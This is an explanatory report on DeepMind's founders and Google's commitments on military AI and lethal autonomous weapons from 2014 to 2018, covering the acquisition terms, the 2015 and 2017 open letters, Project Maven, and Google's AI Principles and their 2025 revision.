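# DeepMind and its founders on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2018

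## What did Google promise about military use when it bought DeepMind in 2014?

DeepMind is a London-based artificial intelligence company that Google has owned since January 2014. Between 2014 and 2018, DeepMind and its three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made a series of commitments against military AI: a reported condition in the sale to Google, open letters in 2015 and 2017, and a public pledge on autonomous weapons in 2018. The sale condition is the oldest of these and probably the broadest, but its exact terms are the hardest to establish because the contract is private.

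Hassabis, the chief executive, was a chess prodigy and designed computer games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander who is now the company's chief AGI scientist. DeepMind's purpose from the start was to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a program that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since school, later ran DeepMind's health division. The company dates from November 2010, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a long article for the magazine 1843 that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources.

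Google paid £400m (about $650m) for DeepMind, according to The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014), or $600m, according to Hodson. Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash, Hodson reports. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would run as a separate entity inside Google. A seller in that position can ask for unusual conditions, which makes the reports of a condition on military use easier to believe.

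### Military use, weapons and autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. A drone that patrols a district and fires on people its software classes as fighters would be one, but a drone whose remote pilot decides on every shot would not, however much software helps to fly it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by former DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, reproduces the text of the pledge that DeepMind signed in 2018, which has a similar definition: "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention".

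A promise to keep AI out of lethal autonomous weapons is much narrower than a promise to keep it away from armies. If an army wanted DeepMind's software to plan its supply convoys, a bar on any military use would forbid the sale. A bar on use in weapons would allow it, since a supply plan injures nobody, but would stop the army from putting the software into a missile's guidance system. A bar on lethal autonomous weapons would allow even the missile, provided that a person chose what it hit. A bar on military use might not cover surveillance by a civilian spy agency, since no army would be involved.

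Journalists and companies often confuse a ban on weapons with a ban on military use. Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules on AI, used to include a section that ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. After Google removed it, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) described it as a section "that prohibited military use". The section had not stopped Google from selling AI to military customers, as TIME had pointed out in August 2024.

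### The evidence for the 2014 bar

The Guardian's report of 27 January 2014 mentions an ethics board but no military condition. It cites The Information, a technology news site, whose sources said Google had agreed to set up the board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Google confirmed the purchase but declined to discuss the terms. The reporter did have military work in mind, since the same article notes that Boston Dynamics, a robotics firm Google had bought a month earlier, held contracts with the US military. But the omission is weak evidence that there was no military condition, because the account of the terms was second-hand and one sentence long, and a board set up to prevent abuse could easily have had a ban on military use to enforce.

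The most detailed description of any document from the sale came five years later, from a person familiar with the transaction who spoke to Hodson. According to this person, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. The wider deal also prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Hodson's account doesn't mention military use. It is consistent with the bar on military use being either a separate clause in the purchase contract or a looser understanding that people later described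 as contractual.

By August 2024 the press was treating the ban as an established fact. TIME wrote, without giving a source, that DeepMind's leaders had "extracted a major promise" from Google never to use their AI for military or surveillance purposes. In an April 2025 interview for the same magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) described a pledge against "military or weapons purposes" and then put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract under which Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis answered at length and did not correct the description. TIME condensed and edited the interview, so it may have cut a minor correction, but it would surely have kept a flat denial that the contract existed.

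*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that, under the acquisition agreement, "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes". Turner does not date the remark, and is a partisan who left DeepMind in June 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon. But the quoted words are from Hassabis, who negotiated the deal.

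In every account that mentions a ban, it covers military use in general, not just weapons. The accounts differ on what else it covered. Hassabis said intelligence, while surveillance appears in TIME's 2024 report and weapons in its 2025 interview. A ban that included intelligence would have kept DeepMind's systems from spy agencies as well as armies. Hassabis's wording deserves the most weight because he is the only named source who was in the negotiations, but it is a spoken summary of a contract and could easily be looser than the clause itself.

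There is fairly good evidence that Google made some such promise, but only weak evidence for any particular wording. Almost all of the evidence comes from DeepMind's side, and none of these accounts quotes a Google negotiator or the contract.

### What the contract might have said

Nobody appears to have published the agreement, so the most important practical questions remain open, including whose technology it covered. The reported wordings all concern DeepMind's technology, so Google's other AI researchers would have been free to work for the military. In 2014 it was fairly easy to tell DeepMind's technology from the rest of Google's, because DeepMind was a separate laboratory in a different country from Google's headquarters. This became much harder after Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, in 2023. "Technology coming out of DeepMind" could then mean most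 of Google's advanced AI or, on a narrow reading, only work that descended from the original London lab.

It is also unclear how long the promise was meant to last. TIME's "never" suggests that it had no end date. But the parties to a contract can generally agree to change it, and if Google and DeepMind did so privately, Google could have begun military sales without breaking any legal obligation. Turner writes that DeepMind "broke its founding promise". Anyone who thinks the founders owed it to the public to honour what they had said about the sale could make that moral judgement, but we would need the contract's text to determine whether anyone broke it.

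The promise could also have been hard to enforce. If Google made it to DeepMind as a company, Google controlled both parties after the sale, and subsidiaries seldom sue their owners. If Google made it to the founders personally, they could in principle have gone to court, but they would have been suing their employer, which also held much of their money. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at probably around £100m in 2019, and a source close to the company suggested that Alphabet, Google's parent, had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payout.

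### The ethics board

The board might have filled the gap if it had real powers. Hodson's source insisted that it did, and that it gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous technology. DeepMind and Google never made the members' names public, but another source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board.

TIME later reported that DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent board would govern the uses of their technology, but that it met once and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles of 2018. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's account. Hodson was writing in 2019, after Google had published the Principles, and still described the founders as sitting members. The board may have survived on paper after it stopped meeting. The accounts also differ on what the board was meant to oversee. The panel in Hodson's article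 had authority over a future AGI, and it is unclear whether it could have stopped Google from selling an ordinary image-recognition system to an air force. According to TIME, the founders wanted the board to oversee Google's use of their technology more generally, which would have included such a sale.

By 2021 oversight of DeepMind's work had moved to Google. DeepMind's leaders had sought more independence for years, but the attempt failed that spring. The Verge, summarising a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, wrote that a different ethics board, "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee the work. Olson identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

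Hassabis came to think little of such arrangements. In Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, which Turner quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis doubts that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He also says it is "not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance", because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided it was better to build trust inside Google and have a seat at the table when a safety question arose. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same pressures as a board member, with less transparency and with equity and friendships at stake. Hassabis's remarks concern AI safety in general and do not mention weapons, but a flat bar on military use, agreed in 2014 for technology that did not yet exist, is a clear case of a bright line drawn years in advance.

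### How the bar ended

No one announced the end of the 2014 ban on military use, and the date it ended is unknown. The record shows that over several years DeepMind lost the separation from Google that the promise depended on.

The health division was the first part of DeepMind to come under Google's direct control. Suleyman had written in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would become part of Google's own health business, and it gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent, so by its own standards it had kept its promise, but Google would now be responsible for keeping it. Google's control over the rest of the company grew after DeepMind's bid for autonomy failed in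 2021 and it merged with Google Brain in 2023. Google included DeepMind's technology in the software of its Cloud business, which sold it to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. One employee told TIME in April 2024 that DeepMind might once have been unhappy to do defence work, but that "this isn't really our decision any more".

Some of that employee's colleagues disagreed. In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the staff, asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to create a new body to keep such users out in future. They said the letter was not about any particular conflict, though they linked to reporting on Google's contract with the Israeli military. They argued that involvement with military and weapon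 manufacturing went against DeepMind's mission statement and Google's AI Principles. In the passages TIME quotes, they do not cite the 2014 ban. It would have been a stronger basis for their argument, since the Principles did not forbid military customers, but the Principles had the advantage of being public.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its Cloud customers. This commitment was much narrower than the one the founders had reportedly secured in 2014, which covered all military use. Armies could still rent DeepMind's models from Google for other work. It was also unclear whether Google could enforce its terms. Several of its workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons,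 the company had limited insight into what government customers did with its systems. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter said that Google had met none of the demands. The dispute has since grown. After Google signed a Pentagon contract in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees were working through the Communication Workers Union to end the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military.

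In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis answered, "No, I don't think so." He said Google had "updated things recently" partly because the world had become much more dangerous and the victory of democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He also pointed out that anyone can use openly released models such as DeepSeek and Llama for anything, and that these are not far behind the best proprietary systems. He said Google's specialised government work would concentrate on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. He also said the principles had not changed and had always required that benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

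The last point is partly right, since Google's 2018 Principles did include a test of that sort alongside their list of forbidden applications. But Perrigo had asked about the 2014 contract, and when Hassabis himself described that contract, he said flatly that the military would not get the technology and mentioned no weighing of benefits. The timing does not fit either. The recent update was evidently the February 2025 revision of the Principles, and by then Google had been selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces for at least ten months.

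The argument from open models supports the claim that military sales do little extra harm better than it explains what happened to Google's promise. If an army can download a nearly equivalent model for free, Google's refusal to sell makes less difference. It makes the least difference for routine work and the most where the best systems have an edge, which is presumably where a defence ministry would be most willing to pay. Turner grants for the sake of argument that the world has become more dangerous, but answers in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google could still have written a contract allowing some military uses and refusing others. That would also have been a retreat from the 2014 promise, though a much smaller one.

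## What did the founders sign in the open letters of 2015 and 2017?

Google's 2014 promise was private. The founders' first public statements on autonomous weapons were two open letters, published in July 2015 and August 2017. Hassabis signed both, and Suleyman signed the second. Legg's name does not appear on any known version of the second letter, and it is unclear whether he or Suleyman signed the first.

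In both letters, the signatories asked governments to act but promised nothing about their own work. So unlike the 2014 bar on military use, the letters did not limit what DeepMind could sell to an army.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted both letters on its website. It is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT.

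In January 2015, all three DeepMind founders signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter does not mention weapons or war. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the letter's text and lists "all three co-founders of Google Deepmind" among more than 70 signatories. Claims that DeepMind's founders signed "the 2015 open letter" may refer to this one.

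### The argument of the 2015 letter

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, came up with the idea for the July letter, according to GBH's *researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it in Buenos Aires at one of the field's main conferences. FLI "helped organize" the letter (Tegmark, *Open letter on AI weapons*, 2015).

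The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons by the absence of human intervention, as does the 2018 pledge. Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". The definition therefore left out most of the weapons that armies used in 2015, including the drones that had caused the most public controversy.

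The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, in practice if not in law. They argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons need no expensive or hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. If one major power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow, and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach the black market, and eventually terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories concluded that the arms race should be stopped before it starts, and that governments should ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

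The conclusion also depends on a ban restraining the major powers. In support of this, the signatories cite a precedent: most chemists and biologists have no wish to build chemical or biological weapons, and they backed the treaties that prohibit them. The signatories also argue from self-interest that if some researchers built AI weapons, the public might turn against AI as a whole and lose its benefits.

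The letter proposes a ban on "offensive" autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", but defines neither term. "Offensive" presumably leaves room for defensive systems, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, but an army can use many weapons for both attack and defence. "Meaningful human control" means that a person must keep real command over the use of force, and states have never agreed on exactly what that requires. Suppose software picks a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve the strike. Few people would call that meaningful control, but the weapon isn't autonomous by the letter's definition, because a human has intervened.

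The signatories did not oppose all military AI. They wrote that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without "creating new tools for killing people". Hassabis thus publicly endorsed a much narrower restriction than the one he had reportedly obtained from Google in private.

### Who signed in 2015

The 2015 letter gathered signatures quickly. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reported over 1,000 signatures from AI and robotics researchers on 28 July 2015, the day of release. A day later, Tegmark reported over 1,700 from researchers and 11,000 from other people. By August 2017 the total had passed 20,000, including more than 3,100 researchers, according to Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017). FLI's page has since shown 34,378 signatures. The researchers' signatures are more informative because anyone could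 sign as an "other endorser", but researchers were always a small minority of signatories.

Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter by the day of its release. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that wants a treaty, listed him among the signatories in a notice that day. His name also appears in an early copy of the letter, *Autonomous Weapons*, from when it had 15,178 signatures.

Neither Legg nor Suleyman appears in that copy, but this is very weak evidence that they did not sign. It names only 12 of the 2,274 researchers who had signed by then, and most of the 12 were heads of laboratories or past presidents of professional bodies. As DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis was a more obvious choice for that list than his co-founders. It is safest to say that he signed the July 2015 letter and that nobody has shown whether the other two did.

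### The 2017 letter

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In December 2016 its member states agreed to begin formal discussions of autonomous weapons, which 19 countries already wanted to ban. The member states set up a group of government experts, which was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) names Brazil in particular among them, and adds that the last international meeting on the subject had been in April 2016.

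Walsh organised the second letter and released it in Melbourne, at a later meeting of the conference where the first was released. This time the signatories were 116 company founders from 26 countries, according to the University of New South Wales press release, which FLI republished as *Killer robots* (2017). Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that had previously been the only company to call formally for a ban, signed first.

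*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is shorter and vaguer than the 2015 letter. The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology for weapons. They offered their engineers' technical advice and regretted the cancelled meeting. They asked states to work hard at preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding instability, and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They did not define an autonomous weapon or ask for a ban.

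The call for a ban is in the press release, which opens with the founders urging the UN to ban the weapons' use internationally. Most coverage followed the press release. Morris (2017) noted in Fortune that the letter was "more circumspect", but the article was still headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

Several signatories of the 2017 letter did want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the press release, Gariepy says that their development "should be banned on an international scale", and Russell supports a treaty to ban them. But the release quotes nobody from DeepMind. Hassabis had already called for a ban in 2015, but for Suleyman, the 2017 letter is evidence only that he wanted the UN to act. A state that favoured voluntary guidelines could have said that it was doing what the letter asked.

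### When Hassabis signed the 2017 letter

The surviving lists of signatories differ on who signed from DeepMind. Suleyman is the only person from the company in the Dutch parliament's copy of *An Open Letter*, and the only one mentioned in the press release and Morris's article. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' copy, Hassabis and Suleyman share a line, and Suleyman appears again alone a few lines down. FLI's page has the shared line but no longer has the duplicate.

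Most likely, Suleyman signed first and Hassabis joined around the time of the launch. The Dutch list has about 115 signatories, from exactly the 26 countries in the press release, so it is almost certainly the list as it stood when Walsh's team wrote the release. The Campaign's copy has about ten more entries, including founders from Latvia and New Zealand, which were not among the 26. Someone apparently added a joint line for DeepMind in the same round of updates and forgot to delete the old one. On its page, FLI invites more companies to join by writing to Walsh, so the list was evidently still growing after publication.

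Conn's article for FLI suggests the delay was short. It is dated 20 August 2017, the day of the launch, and lists both men as signatories. Unless FLI edited it later, Hassabis must have signed by that day, just too late for the press release.

Legg is on none of these lists, although he was eligible as a co-founder. He probably didn't disagree with the letters, because less than a year later all three founders signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as Defense One (2018) reported. One or two founders may have seemed enough to represent the company.

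### Objections to the letters

In 2017, some commentators doubted that countries could agree on a ban, and others doubted that a treaty would be viable. Human Rights Watch replied that none of them was making a serious case for the unchecked development of weapons that lack meaningful human control. This does not really answer the doubters, since a person can think these weapons are terrible and still expect a ban to fail.

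Verification is probably the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft running different software, which its owner could change after the inspectors had left. Inspection is harder still because these weapons, whose cheapness worried the signatories, need no rare material that inspectors could track. The 2015 signatories answered by pointing to earlier treaties, including the one on blinding lasers, but those precedents are mixed. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Armies could also give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas a drone that needs no pilot can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link.

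Even if some governments secretly cheated, a ban could still achieve part of what the signatories wanted. They warned about mass production and a black market, and a government would find it much harder to hide a large export industry than a laboratory. This is a good reply to people who think an unverifiable treaty would be worthless, though it would not reassure a general who expects the other side to cheat.

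Critics can also fairly say that the terms are vague. The 2015 letter gives a clear example at each extreme, the quadcopter that hunts people and the piloted drone, but no rule for the cases in between, where most military software is likely to fall. The 2017 signatories left the definitions to governments and offered technical help. That is reasonable for an open letter, but it also allowed people with quite different views of "control" to sign the same text.

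Another objection is that autonomous weapons might save lives. Morris noted that they could reduce casualties among soldiers, at least those of the richest countries. The 2015 signatories had accepted this, but thought that a government that risked fewer of its own troops would go to war more readily. The argument is stronger for civilians, because a machine does not panic or take revenge, and a careful army could program it to hold fire when in doubt. The signatories' best answer was that weapons this cheap would spread beyond careful armies. Neither letter contains evidence on whether careful armies would save more lives with these weapons than other users would take.

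Some opponents would reject the weapons no matter how accurate they became. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who signed in 2017, said that their use "hurts my sense of ethics". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

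### The UN talks in late 2026

Nine years after the second letter, states still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. The latest attempt was the CCW's five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Nearly 100 of the 128 member states spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swiss news report quoted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Its appeal to states during the conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), still used the 2015 letter's standard of "meaningful human control".

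The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, DeepMind's home country, also resisted binding rules, along with Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

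Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Under the final decision, states will elaborate an instrument by consensus, and government experts will report back in 2028. The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

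Switzerland's foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward", though a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called it "an empty agreement". The decision commits states to drafting a text, but Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding one, and neither has shown any sign of wanting it.

Much of the 2015 forecast has held up. Stanciuc reports that campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. NPR more cautiously describes the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans remotely in control "for now". Anna Hehir of FLI told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups.

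Human Rights Watch urged governments in 2017 to pursue a ban elsewhere if the CCW stalled, and Løvold now recommends the same. States have already banned anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions through treaties concluded outside the CCW, though the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

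## What did DeepMind do when Google worked on Project Maven?

In the second half of 2017, around the time that Hassabis and Suleyman asked the UN to act on autonomous weapons, Google's cloud division began helping the US military analyse drone footage for a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Thousands of Google employees protested when they learned of the work in early 2018. DeepMind told its staff that it was not involved. Its executives reportedly opposed the work, but the company would not comment publicly.

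### What Google supplied

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The first task was to build software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories. Maven also let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places. The US had reportedly used it against the Islamic State since December 2017, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first disclosed Google's role.

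A Google spokesperson said the company was providing access to TensorFlow, its free machine learning toolkit, to help detect objects in unclassified images. The spokesperson said the software "flags images for human review" and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, gave the example of scanning footage for landmines.

Maven flagged objects and people decided what to do about them, so it was not a lethal autonomous weapon. Critics were concerned that some of those decisions would be to kill. In April 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the software would probably flag a person or an object, an analyst would review it, and in some cases the military would then fire a missile at it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, had told an industry audience in 2017 that people and computers would have to work closely together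 to help weapon systems detect objects. Google knew what its code did, but "non-offensive" was a claim about how the Pentagon would use the results, which Google did not control.

EFF also suspected that Google was supplying more than a free toolkit, because protesting employees had implied that Google engineers were working on the project.

*How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi, 2018) pointed out that better analysis of drone footage could reduce civilian casualties by helping operators recognise their intended targets. This humanitarian argument is good if the number of strikes stays the same, but weaker if faster analysis lets an air force find and attack many more targets.

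### The protest

Details of the contract spread on an internal Google mailing list in late February 2018. Gizmodo reported on the contract on 6 March, and Google confirmed the work to Fortune the same day (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). By mid-May, almost 4,000 of Alphabet's 85,000 employees had signed it.

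"We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked that Google cancel its work on Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. Gizmodo reported on 14 May that about a dozen people had resigned.

Google's managers played down the contract. Greene called Google's share of Maven a "tiny piece", and executives put it at $9 million. But The Intercept (2018) revealed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, and that it had tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Google was also competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth at least $10 billion. One employee told Mark Bergen of Bloomberg that managers had recently defended Maven with the "terrible" argument that a less scrupulous rival would do the work if Google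 did not.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) attributes this account to one unnamed person, but later events support it.

The managers were right that the Pentagon would carry on without Google. In the first half of 2026, Maven's software supported the US war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, according to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. But the employees had asked Google to stay out of warfare, and on Maven they got what they wanted.

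Employees have not managed to make Google back down since. The signatories in 2018 made up about 5% of Alphabet's staff, and a similar share of DeepMind's staff signed an unsuccessful letter in May 2024. The 2018 protest was public almost from the start and concerned a contract that was still small, so Google had little to lose by giving in. William Fitzgerald, who helped to organise that protest, has since called it "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appears limited.

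### DeepMind's part in the dispute

Most of what is known about DeepMind's position comes from two news reports of May 2018. Bergen wrote that DeepMind had assured its staff that it was not involved in Maven. His source was one unnamed person familiar with the decision, and a DeepMind spokeswoman declined to comment. Two weeks later, Shane and colleagues reported in the New York Times that unnamed DeepMind executives had said they were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, and that employees at the lab had protested the contract.

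The New York Times article also described a term of the 2014 acquisition agreement that barred military and surveillance use. The article appeared six years before TIME described the bar in similar terms, so the story did not originate in later anger at Google's newer military contracts.

DeepMind's assurance to its staff is plausible because Google Cloud held the contract and TensorFlow came from Google Brain, which was then a separate team. DeepMind's researchers also used TensorFlow, but so did programmers all over the world. DeepMind has since merged with Google Brain, so it could not give the same assurance as easily now.

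The open letters gave DeepMind's executives little basis for objecting to Maven. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said in May 2018 that he too had signed the 2015 letter, but he did not think it ruled out military work. He was fine with providing Gmail to the military, for example, and said that for harder cases there was "a continuum of decisions". He read the letter correctly, since Maven had human reviewers. If DeepMind's executives opposed all military and surveillance work, their position went well beyond anything they had signed publicly and roughly matched the 2014 bar.

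When Google promised in January 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology away from the military, it gave up very little potential revenue. Bergen reports that for many years Google usually ended the government contracts of companies it bought. Boston Dynamics, for example, had earned more than $150 million from federal contracts over 13 years, and those contracts ended the year after Google acquired it. The promise meant giving up more potential revenue after 2015, when Google hired Greene to run its cloud business and she set out to win government customers.

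DeepMind had access to outside advice on weapons. Richard Moyes was a partner of its Ethics & Society group and the director of Article 36, the British non-profit that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". He told Bergen that Maven could be "a stepping stone" to machines that decide what is a target, but he had not discussed the project with DeepMind or Google.

These reports don't show how hard Hassabis, Legg or Suleyman pressed Pichai in private, so it is difficult to say whether DeepMind affected the outcome. Thousands of signatures, the resignations and weeks of bad press would probably have been enough to make Google leave Maven without DeepMind's help. The founders' public silence is easy to explain, since they ran a subsidiary and would have been attacking their own parent company. But in the one dispute of this period over a real military contract, they left the public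 argument to more junior people with less protection. They signed the pledge on autonomous weapons in July 2018, after Google had decided to leave Maven.

### The AI Principles of June 2018

Pichai announced the AI Principles on 7 June, six days after Greene spoke to staff. Google listed seven objectives, such as being "socially beneficial", and four kinds of application that it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

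Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The employees had asked Google to stay out of the business of war altogether, so they got only part of what they wanted.

It is hard to say whether Maven would have passed. The principal purpose of its software was to label objects in video, which does not injure anyone. But if an air force uses the labels to choose targets, one could fairly say that the software "directly" facilitates injury. Google never had to settle the question, because it had already decided to leave the project. Fortune's report on the announcement called the pledge vague in its headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

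For DeepMind's technology, the Principles were much weaker than the 2014 bar. They would have let an army use DeepMind's models to screen recruits, which the bar prohibited. As Hassabis described it, the bar also kept the technology from intelligence agencies, while the Principles excluded only surveillance that broke international norms. The Principles were broader in that they covered all of Google's AI, including Google Brain's work, and ruled out building weapons for any customer, including police forces. But Google had not made the promise to anyone in particular and could change it at any time.

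There is little evidence that DeepMind's founders helped write the Principles. Bergen reported in May that Pichai "and his lieutenants" were drafting them, and mentioned nobody from DeepMind. TIME later reported that the Principles replaced DeepMind's ethics board, which suggests that the founders at least had a strong interest in the wording. If they did influence it, they either failed to get the 2014 terms extended to all of Google or did not try.

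### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its four-item list of applications it would not pursue. The full list was still on its website on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced the new Principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They did not mention weapons or surveillance, or say that Google was removing anything. They wrote that AI had become as pervasive as mobile phones, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should together build AI that "supports national security".

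In place of the list, they promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". They would also consider whether a project needed custom research or could rely on widely available technology. In 2018 Google had applied such tests only to work that its ban on weapons did not already exclude, but after the revision the tests applied to weapons too.

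Hassabis defended the change to Axios about a week later, at an AI summit in Paris. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he said. "We're the same people who we were yesterday." In his view, the world had changed, and he gave much the same reasons and examples as he gave Perrigo two months later, including defences against cyber and biological attacks. He still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the trade-offs.

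His examples do not explain why Google had to remove the ban, because the 2018 Principles already allowed both. They listed cybersecurity as work that Google would continue to do for the military, and a defence against a biological attack is not a weapon.

Critics objected that Google had replaced a commitment with a promise to think carefully. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained of a turn to vague language in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In the Bloomberg column *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, Olson rejected the idea that ethical principles should "evolve" with the market and found it troubling that Hassabis "of all people" had put his name to the change.

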